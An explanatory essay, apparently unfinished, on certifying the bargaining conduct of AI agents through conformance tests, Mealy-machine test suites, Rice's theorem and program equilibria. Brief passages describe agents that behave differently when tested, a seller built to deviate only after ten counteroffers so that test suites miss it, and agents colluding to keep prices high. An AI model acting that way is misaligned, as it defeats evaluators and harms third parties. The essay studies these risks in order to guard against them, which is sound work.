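# Certifying the strategic behavior of AI agents through testing

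## What a certificate of strategic behavior would have to cover

An AI agent is software in which a large language model works on a task by repeatedly planning, acting through tools and observing the outcome. Companies and private users have begun to let agents trade and bargain for them. When agents from different developers meet, each side would like some assurance about how the other's agent will act. One way to give it would be a behavioral certificate, a tester's signed statement of how an agent acts towards others and the conditions under which the statement holds. Whether testing can support such a statement depends a good deal on exactly what the tester claims.

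Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent needs 10,000 valve housings and finds a supplier the manufacturer has never dealt with. The supplier's selling agent offers a price, a delivery date and a promise about quality, and the purchasing agent requests proof that the selling agent bargains in good faith. CCTI, the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, which announced itself in November 2026 with a £2.4 million British government grant, uses nearly the same example to introduce its work. Its solution starts with cryptographic proofs about the supplier's confidential records on production, emissions and finances. Such proofs would help with the promise about quality, but they wouldn't show how the selling agent behaves when it negotiates.

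Parts of this example are already in use. Fortune (2021) described how Walmart used software from the startup Pactum to negotiate with small suppliers, with a reported gain in profitability of 2.8% to 6.8% per deal, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents negotiating supplier contracts at scale. But the example is somewhat ahead of common practice, because it is still unusual for two strangers' agents to deal with each other when both have wide discretion. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 companies tightly limited what their outward-facing agents could do and rarely connected agents to one another by design.

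### Form, ability and disposition

The supplier could answer the request with any of three quite different documents.

A tester might certify the form of the selling agent's messages with a conformance test, which checks an implementation's observable messages against a written specification. The specification would require every offer to carry a price, a quantity and an expiry date in the agreed format, and every acceptance to refer to an existing offer. An agent can pass this test and still lie about how much stock the supplier holds.

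The tester might instead certify ability, meaning that the agent can reach good deals. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes something like this, an exhaustive capabilities audit by authorized third parties that ends in a cryptographic certificate, the agent's "professional license". Even here, a score alone would not be enough. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that when interests conflict only in part, how well an agent plays can be measured only relative to some population of opponents. A selling agent that does well against gullible buyers may do badly against tough ones. The seller's skill can also help or hurt the purchasing agent's company, since the seller can use it to find a deal that suits both companies or to gain at the buyer's expense.

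The purchasing agent asked for a claim about disposition, a lasting tendency in how the agent acts. For example, the claim might be that the agent returns cooperation, does not invent rival bids, and stops pressing for more once it has a reasonable share.

Much of the current work on trust between agents concerns identity and permission rather than strategic behavior. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, advises a service that receives a request from an agent to check the operator's digital signature, confirm that the user's permission covers this exact action, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, asks for open standards on verifiable human authorization in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). *A2AS* (2025) includes "behavior certificates", but these declare what an agent may do,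 such as read certain files or run approved commands. *Delegation Rights* (2026) gets closer to conduct by demanding that certifiers judge whether an agent completes a task within authorized limits and leaves a reviewable record. But the agent's own user sets those limits, and a supplier may well authorize its agent to bluff.

### Why a disposition belongs to a whole policy

A policy is the rule that gives an agent's next action, or the odds of each action, after every possible history, where a history is everything that has passed between the parties so far. A single message from the selling agent shows the policy at only one history. "Returns cooperation" describes how the agent's actions after good treatment compare with its actions after bad treatment. That comparison covers many histories, so no single message can have the property.

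The number of possible histories grows fast with the number of deals. Suppose the two companies deal with each other ten times, and each time the buyer treats the seller either well or badly. Before the tenth deal, the buyer's past conduct can take any of 2⁹ = 512 forms. Over all ten deals there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations, and a selling policy that never randomizes specifies an action for each of them. One complete run of ten deals reveals ten of those actions. Real negotiation happens in free text, which allows far too many histories to list.

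This is also why cryptography alone is not enough. A signature establishes where a message came from. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that selected actions carry a compact proof that they satisfy a formal specification. The purchasing agent could then confirm that this offer breaks no stated rule, but the proof would cover only that offer.

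A tester has to examine the language model together with its scaffold, the software around the model (instructions, memory, tools) that makes it an agent able to buy or sell. The agent's policy depends on both. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in prompt wording among the known weaknesses of language models, so an edit to the instructions may change the policy. Swapping the underlying model may change it more. When Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) re-ran a small book market with different models and different instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes third-party certificates for how independently an agent operates, ties each certificate to a set of technical specifications and an operating environment, and a change to either can invalidate it. A certificate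 for "the supplier's selling agent" would be close to meaningless unless it specified the version.

### Dividing a surplus

Good faith in the example has at least two parts, and the first concerns price. A buyer's or seller's reservation price is the worst price they would still accept. If the manufacturer would pay at most €50 per housing and the supplier would accept no less than €40, the €10 gap is the surplus that bargaining divides between them. At €45 each side gains €5, while at €49 the supplier gains €9 and the manufacturer €1.

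Now suppose the supplier's costs are higher and its reservation price is €48. The surplus shrinks to €2, and the same €49 splits it evenly. An observer who sees only the price cannot tell whether the selling agent took nine tenths of the surplus or half. The purchasing agent is in this position, because each side has good reason to keep its reservation price secret. A tester who assigns the reservation prices can compute the split across many pairs of values. The tester can then check a claim such as "takes about half the surplus", which is again a claim about the policy over a range of cases.

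Half may not be the right standard, since the supplier pays for an agent that serves the supplier. According to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays the Financial Times, Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers look after a client's interests while keeping the outcome fair. It is studying norms for negotiation between models, and has explored a document, signed by the user, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. If such mandates became common, certification would be easier, because "keeps to these written rules" is a much more definite criterion than "bargains in good faith".

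### Keeping a deal going

The other part of good faith concerns what happens after the handshake, when the companies trade month after month. Each month the supplier can ship full quality or quietly cut corners, and the manufacturer can pay on time or invent a dispute and delay. Call the decent option cooperating and the other defecting. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this situation. The payoffs below are those of Tewolde and colleagues, with the buyer's first in each pair:

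| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the seller defects, the buyer gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The buyer therefore does better by defecting whatever the seller does, and the same is true for the seller. In a single round, both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

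Repetition changes this if neither side knows which round is the last. Let δ be the probability that another round follows. Grim trigger is the policy that cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever. Against it, a player who always cooperates expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets 3 now and at most 1 in each later round, for an expected total of at most 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one half or more. At δ = 0.8, the value in the main experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, cooperating yields 10 and defecting at once yields at most 7. Tit-for-tat is a milder policy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. It did particularly well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

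Tewolde and colleagues note that permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Two perfectly rational agents can therefore end up in steady cooperation or steady defection, and game theory does not determine which. The manufacturer could not tell from a certificate of ability, however strong, which to expect.

### What a peaceful record leaves out

Suppose the supplier offers as proof a record of fifty months of trade with another customer, in which both sides always cooperated. Consider two selling policies, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and suppose a bank error delays the customer's payment in month 51.

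| Month | Buyer | Seller on tit-for-tat | Seller on grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 51 | defects (late payment) | cooperates | cooperates |
| 52 | cooperates | defects | defects |
| 53 onwards | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

The two columns match for fifty months. Both policies produce the peaceful record with probability 1, so by Bayes' rule the record doesn't change the odds between them, and neither would five hundred peaceful months. But the difference between the policies matters a lot to the customer. From month 53 on, the customer gets 2 a month against tit-for-tat, but can get at most 1 against grim trigger, by defecting as well. With δ = 0.8, the expected totals from that month on are 10 and 5.

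A seller that cooperates unconditionally would have produced the same record. Certifying that policy is awkward, because a customer who read the certificate would learn that the seller does not penalize late payment.

A tester, unlike a well-behaved customer, can deliberately pay late. One late payment followed by a punctual one distinguishes tit-for-tat from grim trigger within two months. It does not distinguish either from a policy that forgives a late payment on a small order and retaliates on a large one, or from one that forgives once and never again. The agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, observe that every form of evaluation assumes that behavior in the test is informative about behavior in deployment. A premise that links the two but that the tests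 do not themselves establish is a bridge assumption, and any claim about disposition needs at least one.

### Who would rely on it

The manufacturer, as counterparty, has the narrowest need. It needs to know how this version of the selling agent now treats a buyer like itself on an order of this size. An average over all customers would not help much if the agent treats new customers worst. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what an AI-generated behavioral assessment must include before anyone can act on it: provenance, scope, freshness, a statement of confidence or uncertainty, and information on where it applies.

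A marketplace that hosts both agents is better placed than the manufacturer. It can bind its members to common rules, which Reid and colleagues call federated governance, and it may see thousands of dealings for each one the manufacturer sees. It needs test results that can be compared between agents and that hold when an agent deals with the mix of agents actually trading there. It also needs a way to withdraw a certificate quickly. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* acknowledges that there is still no formal protocol for issuing certificates, renewing them or revoking them in an emergency.

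Insurers need to know how often an agent of this type causes a loss and how large the loss is. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the startup AIUC has raised 40 million dollars for an insurance-backed standard on agent security and reliability. Neely names jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), hallucinations and data leaks as risks, but not bargaining conduct. An insurer would also care about how losses cluster. Many running agents can share one specification, and Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw then repeats across all of them, so many policyholders could have losses at the same time.

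Regulators have so far concentrated on more basic matters. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital agency, is setting up a focus group that aims to keep agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). If regulators turn to strategic behavior, they will have to protect people outside the deal, whose interests can conflict with those of the traders. Tewolde and colleagues caution that cooperation between agents may amount to collusion. If two rival suppliers' agents reliably return each other's cooperation, they could keep the price of valve housings high for every manufacturer in the market. A certificate that a supplier's agent "returns cooperation" would reassure the purchasing agent only if it also specified which parties the supplier's agent cooperates with.

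## What finite test suites establish about message formats

A pass in a conformance test is the easiest to interpret of all the evidence the supplier could show the purchasing agent. Computer scientists have worked on such tests since the 1950s, and they can prove that a finite list of tests catches every error if the tested implementation stays below some limit of complexity. The tester has to assume that limit, because the tests cannot establish it. Unlike other bridge assumptions, this one can be stated exactly, along with how much testing it requires.

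### A bargaining protocol as a Mealy machine

The theory treats both the specification and the implementation as Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has a finite number of states, one of which is the starting state. In each state, every input produces one output and determines the next state, which can be the current one. The table below specifies a simple selling agent with three states and four inputs. Each cell gives the output and then the next state.

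| State | Request | Counteroffer | Accept | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Idle** | offer → Open | error → Idle | error → Idle | error → Idle |
| **Open** | offer → Open | offer → Open | receipt → Agreed | closed → Idle |
| **Agreed** | error → Agreed | error → Agreed | error → Agreed | error → Agreed |

A test is a sequence of inputs sent from the starting state. An implementation passes if it returns the same outputs as the specification would, and it is correct if it does so for every sequence, however long. Vaandrager and Melse (2025) give the basic argument for why finite testing falls short of this in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test in a suite has N inputs, an implementation can follow the specification for N inputs and then deviate from it. This implementation would pass every test despite being incorrect, so no finite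 suite can detect every incorrect implementation.

Testers get around this by assuming that the implementation under test belongs to a specified set of possible implementations, called a fault domain. The most studied fault domain contains all machines with at most m states. For any m, there is a finite test suite, called m-complete, that only the correct implementations in the domain pass. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently found a practical way to build one, now known as the W-method.

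### The W-method, step by step

Let n be the number of states in the specification, here three, and let k = m − n be the number of extra states the tester allows for.

The tester begins by reaching every transition. The shortest ways to reach the three states are to send nothing (Idle), a request (Open), or a request and then an acceptance (Agreed). Appending each of the four inputs to each of these three sequences gives 12 sequences, and including the empty sequence makes 13.

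Next the tester extends each of the 13 with every input sequence of length 0 to k. With no extra states this adds nothing. With one extra state there are 1 + 4 = 5 extensions, and with two there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21.

Finally, the tester must identify the state the machine is now in, which no message reveals directly. Two probes are enough here. A request gets an offer in Idle and Open but an error in Agreed, while a counteroffer gets an offer in Open but an error in Idle and Agreed. Each probe may change the state, so the tester resets the machine and repeats the whole sequence before sending the second probe. For a specification with n distinguishable states, n − 1 probes are always enough.

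The suite therefore has at most 13 × (1 + 4 + … + 4ᵏ) × 2 tests:

| Extra states allowed (k) | States in the implementation, at most | Tests, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 26 |
| 1 | 4 | 130 |
| 2 | 5 | 546 |
| 10 | 13 | 36,350,626 |

The true numbers are somewhat lower, since some sequences coincide and others are beginnings of longer ones.

This catches everything in the domain because it tests every transition from every state. The probes show that the implementation has at least three distinct states, one reached by each of the three shortest sequences. If it has at most 3 + k states, at most k are left to find. Each further step outward from the three known states must reach at least one new state until none remain, so every hidden state lies within k inputs of a known one. The extensions reach all of the hidden states, the extra input from the first step tries every transition out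 of them, and the probes check where each transition leads.

### A seller that changes after the tenth counteroffer

Suppose the supplier's software follows the table through nine counteroffers but, after the tenth, answers every withdrawal with an error, so the buyer cannot withdraw. To do this, the software has to count counteroffers, so it needs eleven states in place of the single state Open, one for each count from zero to ten. That makes 13 states in all, ten more than the specification has.

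An agent that behaves correctly until the tenth offer and then changes therefore has an ordinary fault that sits in extra states. The suite for two extra states misses it because its longest test has six messages, and exposing the fault takes twelve (a request, ten counteroffers and a withdrawal). Anyone who suspected this fault could write that one test by hand. The bound is as high as 36 million tests because testers don't know in advance which twelve messages to send. At one test per second, the whole suite would take nearly fourteen months.

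Counting to ten also takes very little memory. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, and that a tester who sees only messages usually has no sensible way to set a small upper bound on that number. An agent whose scaffold keeps the full text of the conversation can in principle be in a different state after every history, so assuming "at most two extra states" would be indefensible for such an agent.

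A second mismatch is that a Mealy machine of this kind always gives the same output to the same sequence, whereas a language model may not. Vaandrager and Melse leave for future work the extension of their results to machines with observable nondeterminism. When an agent randomizes, one pass on a sequence does not establish how it will answer that sequence next time, so the tester has to rely on statistics.

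### What the newer fault domains buy

The exponential growth in k is an old complaint. Hennie wrote in 1964 that checking experiments would need further work before they could handle appreciably more states, and Vaandrager and Melse present their paper as the answer. They change what the tester assumes. Instead of bounding the number of states, the tester assumes that every state of the implementation lies within k inputs of a state that one of the specification's shortest sequences reaches. (The formal domain also includes machines in which two of those sequences lead to equivalent states. The probes expose these at once.)

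The old suites are stronger than their inventors had shown, because the completeness argument above relies on the depth of the hidden states rather than their number. The W-method's suite needs no additions to give this stronger guarantee. In the bargaining example, the 130 tests for k = 1 are complete for machines of up to 13 states, rather than four, as long as the hidden ones are one input away. The 546 tests for k = 2 cover up to 53 states. The gain is much larger for a real protocol. For a model of the server side of TCP, the internet's basic transport protocol, with 55 states and 13 inputs, Vaandrager and Melse calculate that the domain for k = 2 contains machines with up to 9,309 states.

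But the seller that counts to ten also has 13 states, and the 130 tests still miss it because its faulty state is ten counteroffers away from the nearest known one. The new domains allow many more hidden states, but only close to known states, and a strategic change of behavior late in a negotiation is almost by definition far from them.

Whether a suite has the stronger guarantee also depends on the method that generated it. Vaandrager and Melse show that two families of suites, Wp (which includes the W-method) and HSI, have it, while three popular methods that produce smaller suites do not always have it. Their example is a turnstile with two states and two inputs, coin and push. SPYH, one of the three methods, produces five tests for it, which are complete for machines of up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse construct a faulty turnstile with five states, all within one input of the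 known ones, that passes all five tests but fails on the input sequence coin, push, coin, push. A tester who certifies a suite as "complete for three states" should therefore name the method, since a W-method suite with the same label would have caught this turnstile.

It is still an open question how often real faults fall within the new domains for small k. Some evidence on faults outside the assumed domain is encouraging. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments by Hübner, Huang and Peleska (2019), who planted errors in software for a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites from the W-method and its relatives found clearly more errors than random testing did, even where the software's behavior violated the testers' assumptions. However, those errors came from automatic mutation, and nobody had designed them to escape notice.

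### The Model Context Protocol's suite

The protocols that agents use today are larger than this example, and their maintainers build tests differently. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for how an agent uses outside tools and data. Its specification is in English, and the maintainers of each software development kit (SDK), the library developers use to work with the protocol, translate it into code. Two SDKs can therefore behave differently even when the maintainers of both claim compliance.

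Under SEP-2484, a rule of the Model Context Protocol project, a proposal that changes observable protocol behavior cannot become final until its sponsor makes sure that a test scenario exists and that the proposal's reference implementation passes it. A traceability file accompanies the scenario and lists every requirement that the proposal states with words such as MUST or SHOULD, with either a check for each one or a reason for leaving it out. If a test and the specification disagree, the specification takes precedence and the test counts as a bug. Paul Carleton, an MCP maintainer at Anthropic, describes the specification of 28 July 2026 as the first release under this requirement. According to the announcement of Carleton's (2026) conference talk, hosted tests for clients and servers already in use are also planned, which would extend the program beyond SDKs.

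The rule defines observable behavior as whatever a conformant peer can detect by inspecting messages, plus technical side effects such as status codes, dropped connections and exit codes. Proposals without any such behavior are exempt, as are proposals about governance and non-binding guidelines. This boundary is sensible for a message standard, and it matches fairly exactly the limit of what the tests can check.

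Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* uses the results to grade SDKs, requiring a pass rate of 100% for the first tier and 80% for the second, with no minimum for the third. The rate excludes pending, skipped and disputed tests, as well as tests for experimental features. Maintainers run the suite themselves and publish the results, and a working group decides on the tier. The group may move an SDK out of the first tier if any test on its latest stable release fails continuously for four weeks, and out of the second if more than 20% do. Most proposals for certifying agents don't include a way to withdraw a grade.

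A rate of 100% means the SDK passed every applicable check, each of which traces to a sentence in the specification. It is not a completeness result in the sense of Vasilevskii and Chow, because the rule measures coverage by requirements and assumes no fault domain. An SDK could pass every check and still violate a requirement in a situation the checks don't create.

### Agent2Agent's kit and the live endpoints

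For the valve housings, the more relevant standard is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. It covers how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque: a client sees none of its tools, memory, model or plans. The client gets an Agent Card, a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it, and then a task that moves between named states. The nine possible states include "working", "input required" and four final states, such as "completed" and "rejected". Sending a message to a finished task must produce one particular error, and trying to cancel it must produce another. The core of A2A therefore looks much like a Mealy machine, and conformance theory fits it well.

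A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* lists a Technology Compatibility Kit for testing implementations among the official repositories. According to A2A Project's *Learn About a Requirement*, the kit tests most requirements by sending a sample input over each of three transports and checking for success, for a correctly structured reply or for the expected error. Requirements that involve several operations have their own test modules. According to SkillsMP's *run-tck*, a copy of an instruction file from the same repository, failing a MUST requirement blocks compatibility, failing a SHOULD requirement does not, and the kit skips optional features that the agent has not declared.

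These tests often involve no agent. To test the Python SDK, the maintainers generate a small program from scenario files, and SkillsMP's *a2a-python-sut* shows that this program chooses its behavior based on the opening characters of the message's ID. An ID such as "tck-complete-task-1234", an example SkillsMP gives for the kit's Java counterpart, triggers the matching scenario. This is a legitimate way to check an SDK, since the aim is to see whether the library carries each kind of reply correctly. But no language model decides anything in such a test, so a pass is evidence only about the library.

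It is usually claimed that hardly any of the agents companies run comply with A2A. *a2a-compliance* (UltraSkye, 2026), the documentation of an independent testing tool, attributes to A2A's maintainers the finding that real-world compliance is "near zero", but gives no count. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports a search for Agent Cards on every host in a large catalog of programming interfaces. Among the 20,185 hosts that answered, 65 providers served a card. Ten of the cards passed every structural check, 14 had minor defects and 41 failed a hard requirement.

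These figures need correction because Lane seems to have graded by an outdated format. Lane's stated standard is version 1.0, but the checks count the field "supportedInterfaces" as an error. Version 1.0 introduced that field, as Ghumare and Quarkus's release notes for the Java SDK both confirm. One of Lane's ten conformant cards also uses "preferredTransport", which version 1.0 dropped. Lane may therefore have misclassified some of the 41 failures and some of the ten passes.

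The broader finding probably still holds, because 12 cards give the agent's skills as something other than a list, which would be wrong in either version, and 15 providers still publish at an address where current clients do not look. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), which summarizes a report on the same survey, attributes this to missing feedback, since a company that publishes a faulty card gets no response that would reveal the fault, even though a good test kit exists.

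All of this concerns the card, which an agent publishes before any conversation starts. Lane sent no tasks, so the share of live agents that exchange messages correctly is still unknown, and no published measurement supports the "near zero" claim. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* warns that a client written for version 0.3 immediately fails to parse a 1.0 card. A claim of conformance to A2A therefore needs a version number, just as a certificate for the selling agent does.

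### The offer inside the message

Two sellers could both implement the bargaining table without fault. One asks €49.90 per housing and repeats that figure after every counteroffer. The other starts at the same price but lowers it towards the buyer's. In the table, both reply to a counteroffer with "offer", so their records are identical in every test, and even running all 36 million tests would not distinguish them.

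A tester could make prices part of the inputs. With prices in whole cents from €40 to €50, the table's single counteroffer would become 1,001 different ones, for a total of 1,004 inputs. The W-method's bound for one extra state would rise from 130 tests to about six million. That is a lot of tests to run, but the main obstacle is specifying the right replies. A conformance test compares a reply with the right reply, so somebody has to specify the right reply to a counteroffer of €43.17. A2A does not include such specifications. As Ghumare notes, it does not even define what an agent's skills mean, and describes them only by names, tags and examples.

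Some rules of conduct could move into a specification, such as "A seller must not raise its price after a counteroffer," which a buyer can check from the messages alone. The messages may not be enough to check "A seller must not take much more than half the surplus," because the split depends on the seller's secret reservation price, which they need not reveal. Under MCP's rule for new proposals, this requirement would presumably count as not observable in the protocol. The sponsor would write down a reason for excluding it, and a proposal containing only such requirements would need no test.

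## What can be proved about an agent from its program

Conformance tests use only the selling agent's inputs and outputs. If the supplier also gives a tester the agent's complete program, the tester can reason about histories that nobody has tried and, for some programs, prove a claim about all of them. But no single procedure can do this for every program, and language models are among the hardest cases.

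### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program depend on its text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines or containing the word "discount", and a tester can check these by reading it. Others, such as never offering a price above €50, depend only on the program's behavior, meaning the output it gives for each input. Two programs with very different texts have the same behavioral properties if they give the same output for every input.

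Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, as formulated in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), states that a behavioral property of programs is decidable if and only if it is trivial. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. It is decidable if a single procedure, given any program, always finishes and correctly determines whether the program has the property. The paper cautions that the theorem does not rule out determining this for a particular program.

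Rice's theorem rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure solves it for all programs. Suppose some procedure H did. A programmer could then write a program that runs H on its own text, then loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Either output would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

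Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to the selling agent, because it covers programs that may never answer, and a usable agent always does. Matos (2016) points out in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* that the theorem is false for the primitive recursive functions, a large class whose programs always finish. For instance, a tester can decide whether such an agent cooperates in the first round by running it for one round. Whether a tester can decide if the agent always cooperates therefore needs a separate proof.

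### An agent that waits for a program to halt

Let M be any program, and suppose an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no last round. In round t, the agent runs M from the beginning for t steps. It defects if M has halted by then and cooperates otherwise.

This agent always answers, since in round t it runs M for only t steps. If M halts after a million steps, the agent cooperates for 999,999 rounds and then defects forever. The agent therefore always cooperates if and only if M never halts. A procedure that could correctly grant or refuse the certificate "always cooperates" for every agent would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. In Matos's abstract version, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary primitive recursive function ever outputs zero, even though a program can always compute whether M has halted within t steps.

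A test can therefore refute the claim that an agent always cooperates but never confirm it, because the agent may still defect later. Suppose M searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Certifying that this agent always cooperates amounts to proving Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists. Computer searches have found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so the agent would cooperate for at least 10¹⁸ rounds, but even that record would not prove that it always cooperates.

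*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) cites a result from around 1960 about the class of all programs that always finish. Whatever a general procedure can decide about the behavior of these programs by reading their text, it can also decide by running them and observing their outputs. Reading the program therefore gives a tester an advantage only if the tester knows more about what kind of program it is.

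### Fifty rounds

The question becomes decidable if the game has a fixed end and the agent never randomizes, because a tester could in principle try every situation. But a 50-round game has 2⁵⁰ − 1 situations, or about 10¹⁵, by the same count that gave 1,023 for ten deals. Trying them all at a million per second would take almost 36 years.

That is the work required of a tester who ignores the program's text. The waiting agent ignores its opponent, so anyone who reads its program can determine its moves in all 50 rounds by running M for 50 steps. Tit-for-tat stores only the opponent's last move. It has two states and two inputs, so checking four transitions covers all 10¹⁵ situations and any longer game. The difficulty of a proof depends much more on how the program works than on the number of histories.

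An agent that reads free text has too many possible inputs to check them all. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) note that a system with L-bit inputs has 2^L possible inputs to check. A message of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 bits, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible messages of that length. Every real computer has finite memory, so in theory someone could check everything it might do, but Melo and colleagues observe that this would require a much larger computer.

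### Agents built for checking

It is still possible to prove things about particular programs. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argued that one agent could never reliably find out another's decision rule by reading its source code. Replies pointed out that it is easy to write a program that provably halts, and that languages such as Coq use a type system to restrict what programmers can write, so that every accepted program halts.

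Melo and colleagues recommend applying this approach to AI by building systems from components with proven properties. Their most practical proposal is a filter, in which a judge program checks each of the model's outputs and the system replaces any rejected output with an approved one. As long as the model and the judge both finish running, the combined system's outputs always pass the judge's check, whatever the model produces.

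The supplier could apply this idea by having a language model write the messages and a short tit-for-tat program decide each month whether to order a full-quality shipment. The tester could prove from the program alone that the shipment orders reciprocate cooperation, but that proof would not cover what the model writes. A judge for "does not invent rival bids" would need to know which bids exist, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

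Melo and colleagues overstate the effect of halting, however, when they claim that a system's other properties become decidable once it is certain to halt. The waiting agent is a counterexample, since it finishes its work in every round, yet no general procedure can decide the question for agents like it. The question becomes decidable when both the agent's whole lifetime and the size of its inputs are limited, because the agent can then meet only finitely many histories. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that would set such a limit. They also warn that placing a model in a loop, as agent scaffolds do, can break a guarantee that held for each single output.

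### Programs that read each other

Proofs about strategic behavior are most developed in a setting that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses a move in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Against it, a player who submits the same program gets 2, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. Verification is easy because the program compares texts instead of analyzing behavior. But Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, objects that the arrangement is fragile, since an extra comment in one program, or a translation from Python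 to C++, turns cooperation into defection.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace the comparison with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes this assumption explicit in its own derivation.

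What happens when two FairBots meet is less obvious. Each seems to wait for the other, so it looks as if both searches must fail. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got this wrong at first, with no exceptions. The two programs in fact cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem is that if the axioms prove □P → P, they also prove P. The argument has four steps:

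1. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".
2. The code of the two programs gives □A → B and □B → A.
3. If "A and B" is provable, so are A and B separately, and by step 2 both are then true. Hence □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B". Both searches find their proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument uses only one rule from each program, so the two can differ in language and style. But it assumes that the programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch limits the search to proofs of fewer than k characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for this limited search. Two FairBots with this limit cooperate if k is large enough. So do any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate, if their search limits are large enough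 and grow fast enough with the length of the opponent's program.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot requires a second proof, from slightly stronger axioms, that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. FairBot and PrudentBot are "modal agents", meaning that their moves depend only on which statements about the opponent's moves are provable. Restricting the form of the program again makes verification possible, because an algorithm can work out the result for any two modal agents without running either program's proof search.

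The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld found a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies its move. Without ε, two copies would simulate each other forever. With ε = 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates and every level above copies it, so both players cooperate.

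To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent's program cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and under the same payoffs the opponent's expected payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p. For any ε below one half, this reaches its maximum of 2 at p = 1. An unconditional defector gets 1.10 at ε = 0.05. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that this program and a proof-based FairBot also form a cooperative equilibrium.

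The simulation is an unusually good test. The opponent's program receives the same input in the simulation as in the game, so it cannot behave well only when tested. The bridge assumption therefore holds by construction, as long as the submitted program is the one that plays and has no other source of information.

That condition is hard to meet in trade, and Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup. In bargaining, the selling agent's program might well contain the supplier's reservation price, so the supplier could hardly show the program to the buyer, though it might show it to a tester bound to secrecy. Mutual cooperation also doesn't determine how the two sides split the €10 surplus per housing, and Barasz and colleagues report that their approach gives no insight into how to resolve such bargaining conflicts.

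### Why a language model is harder

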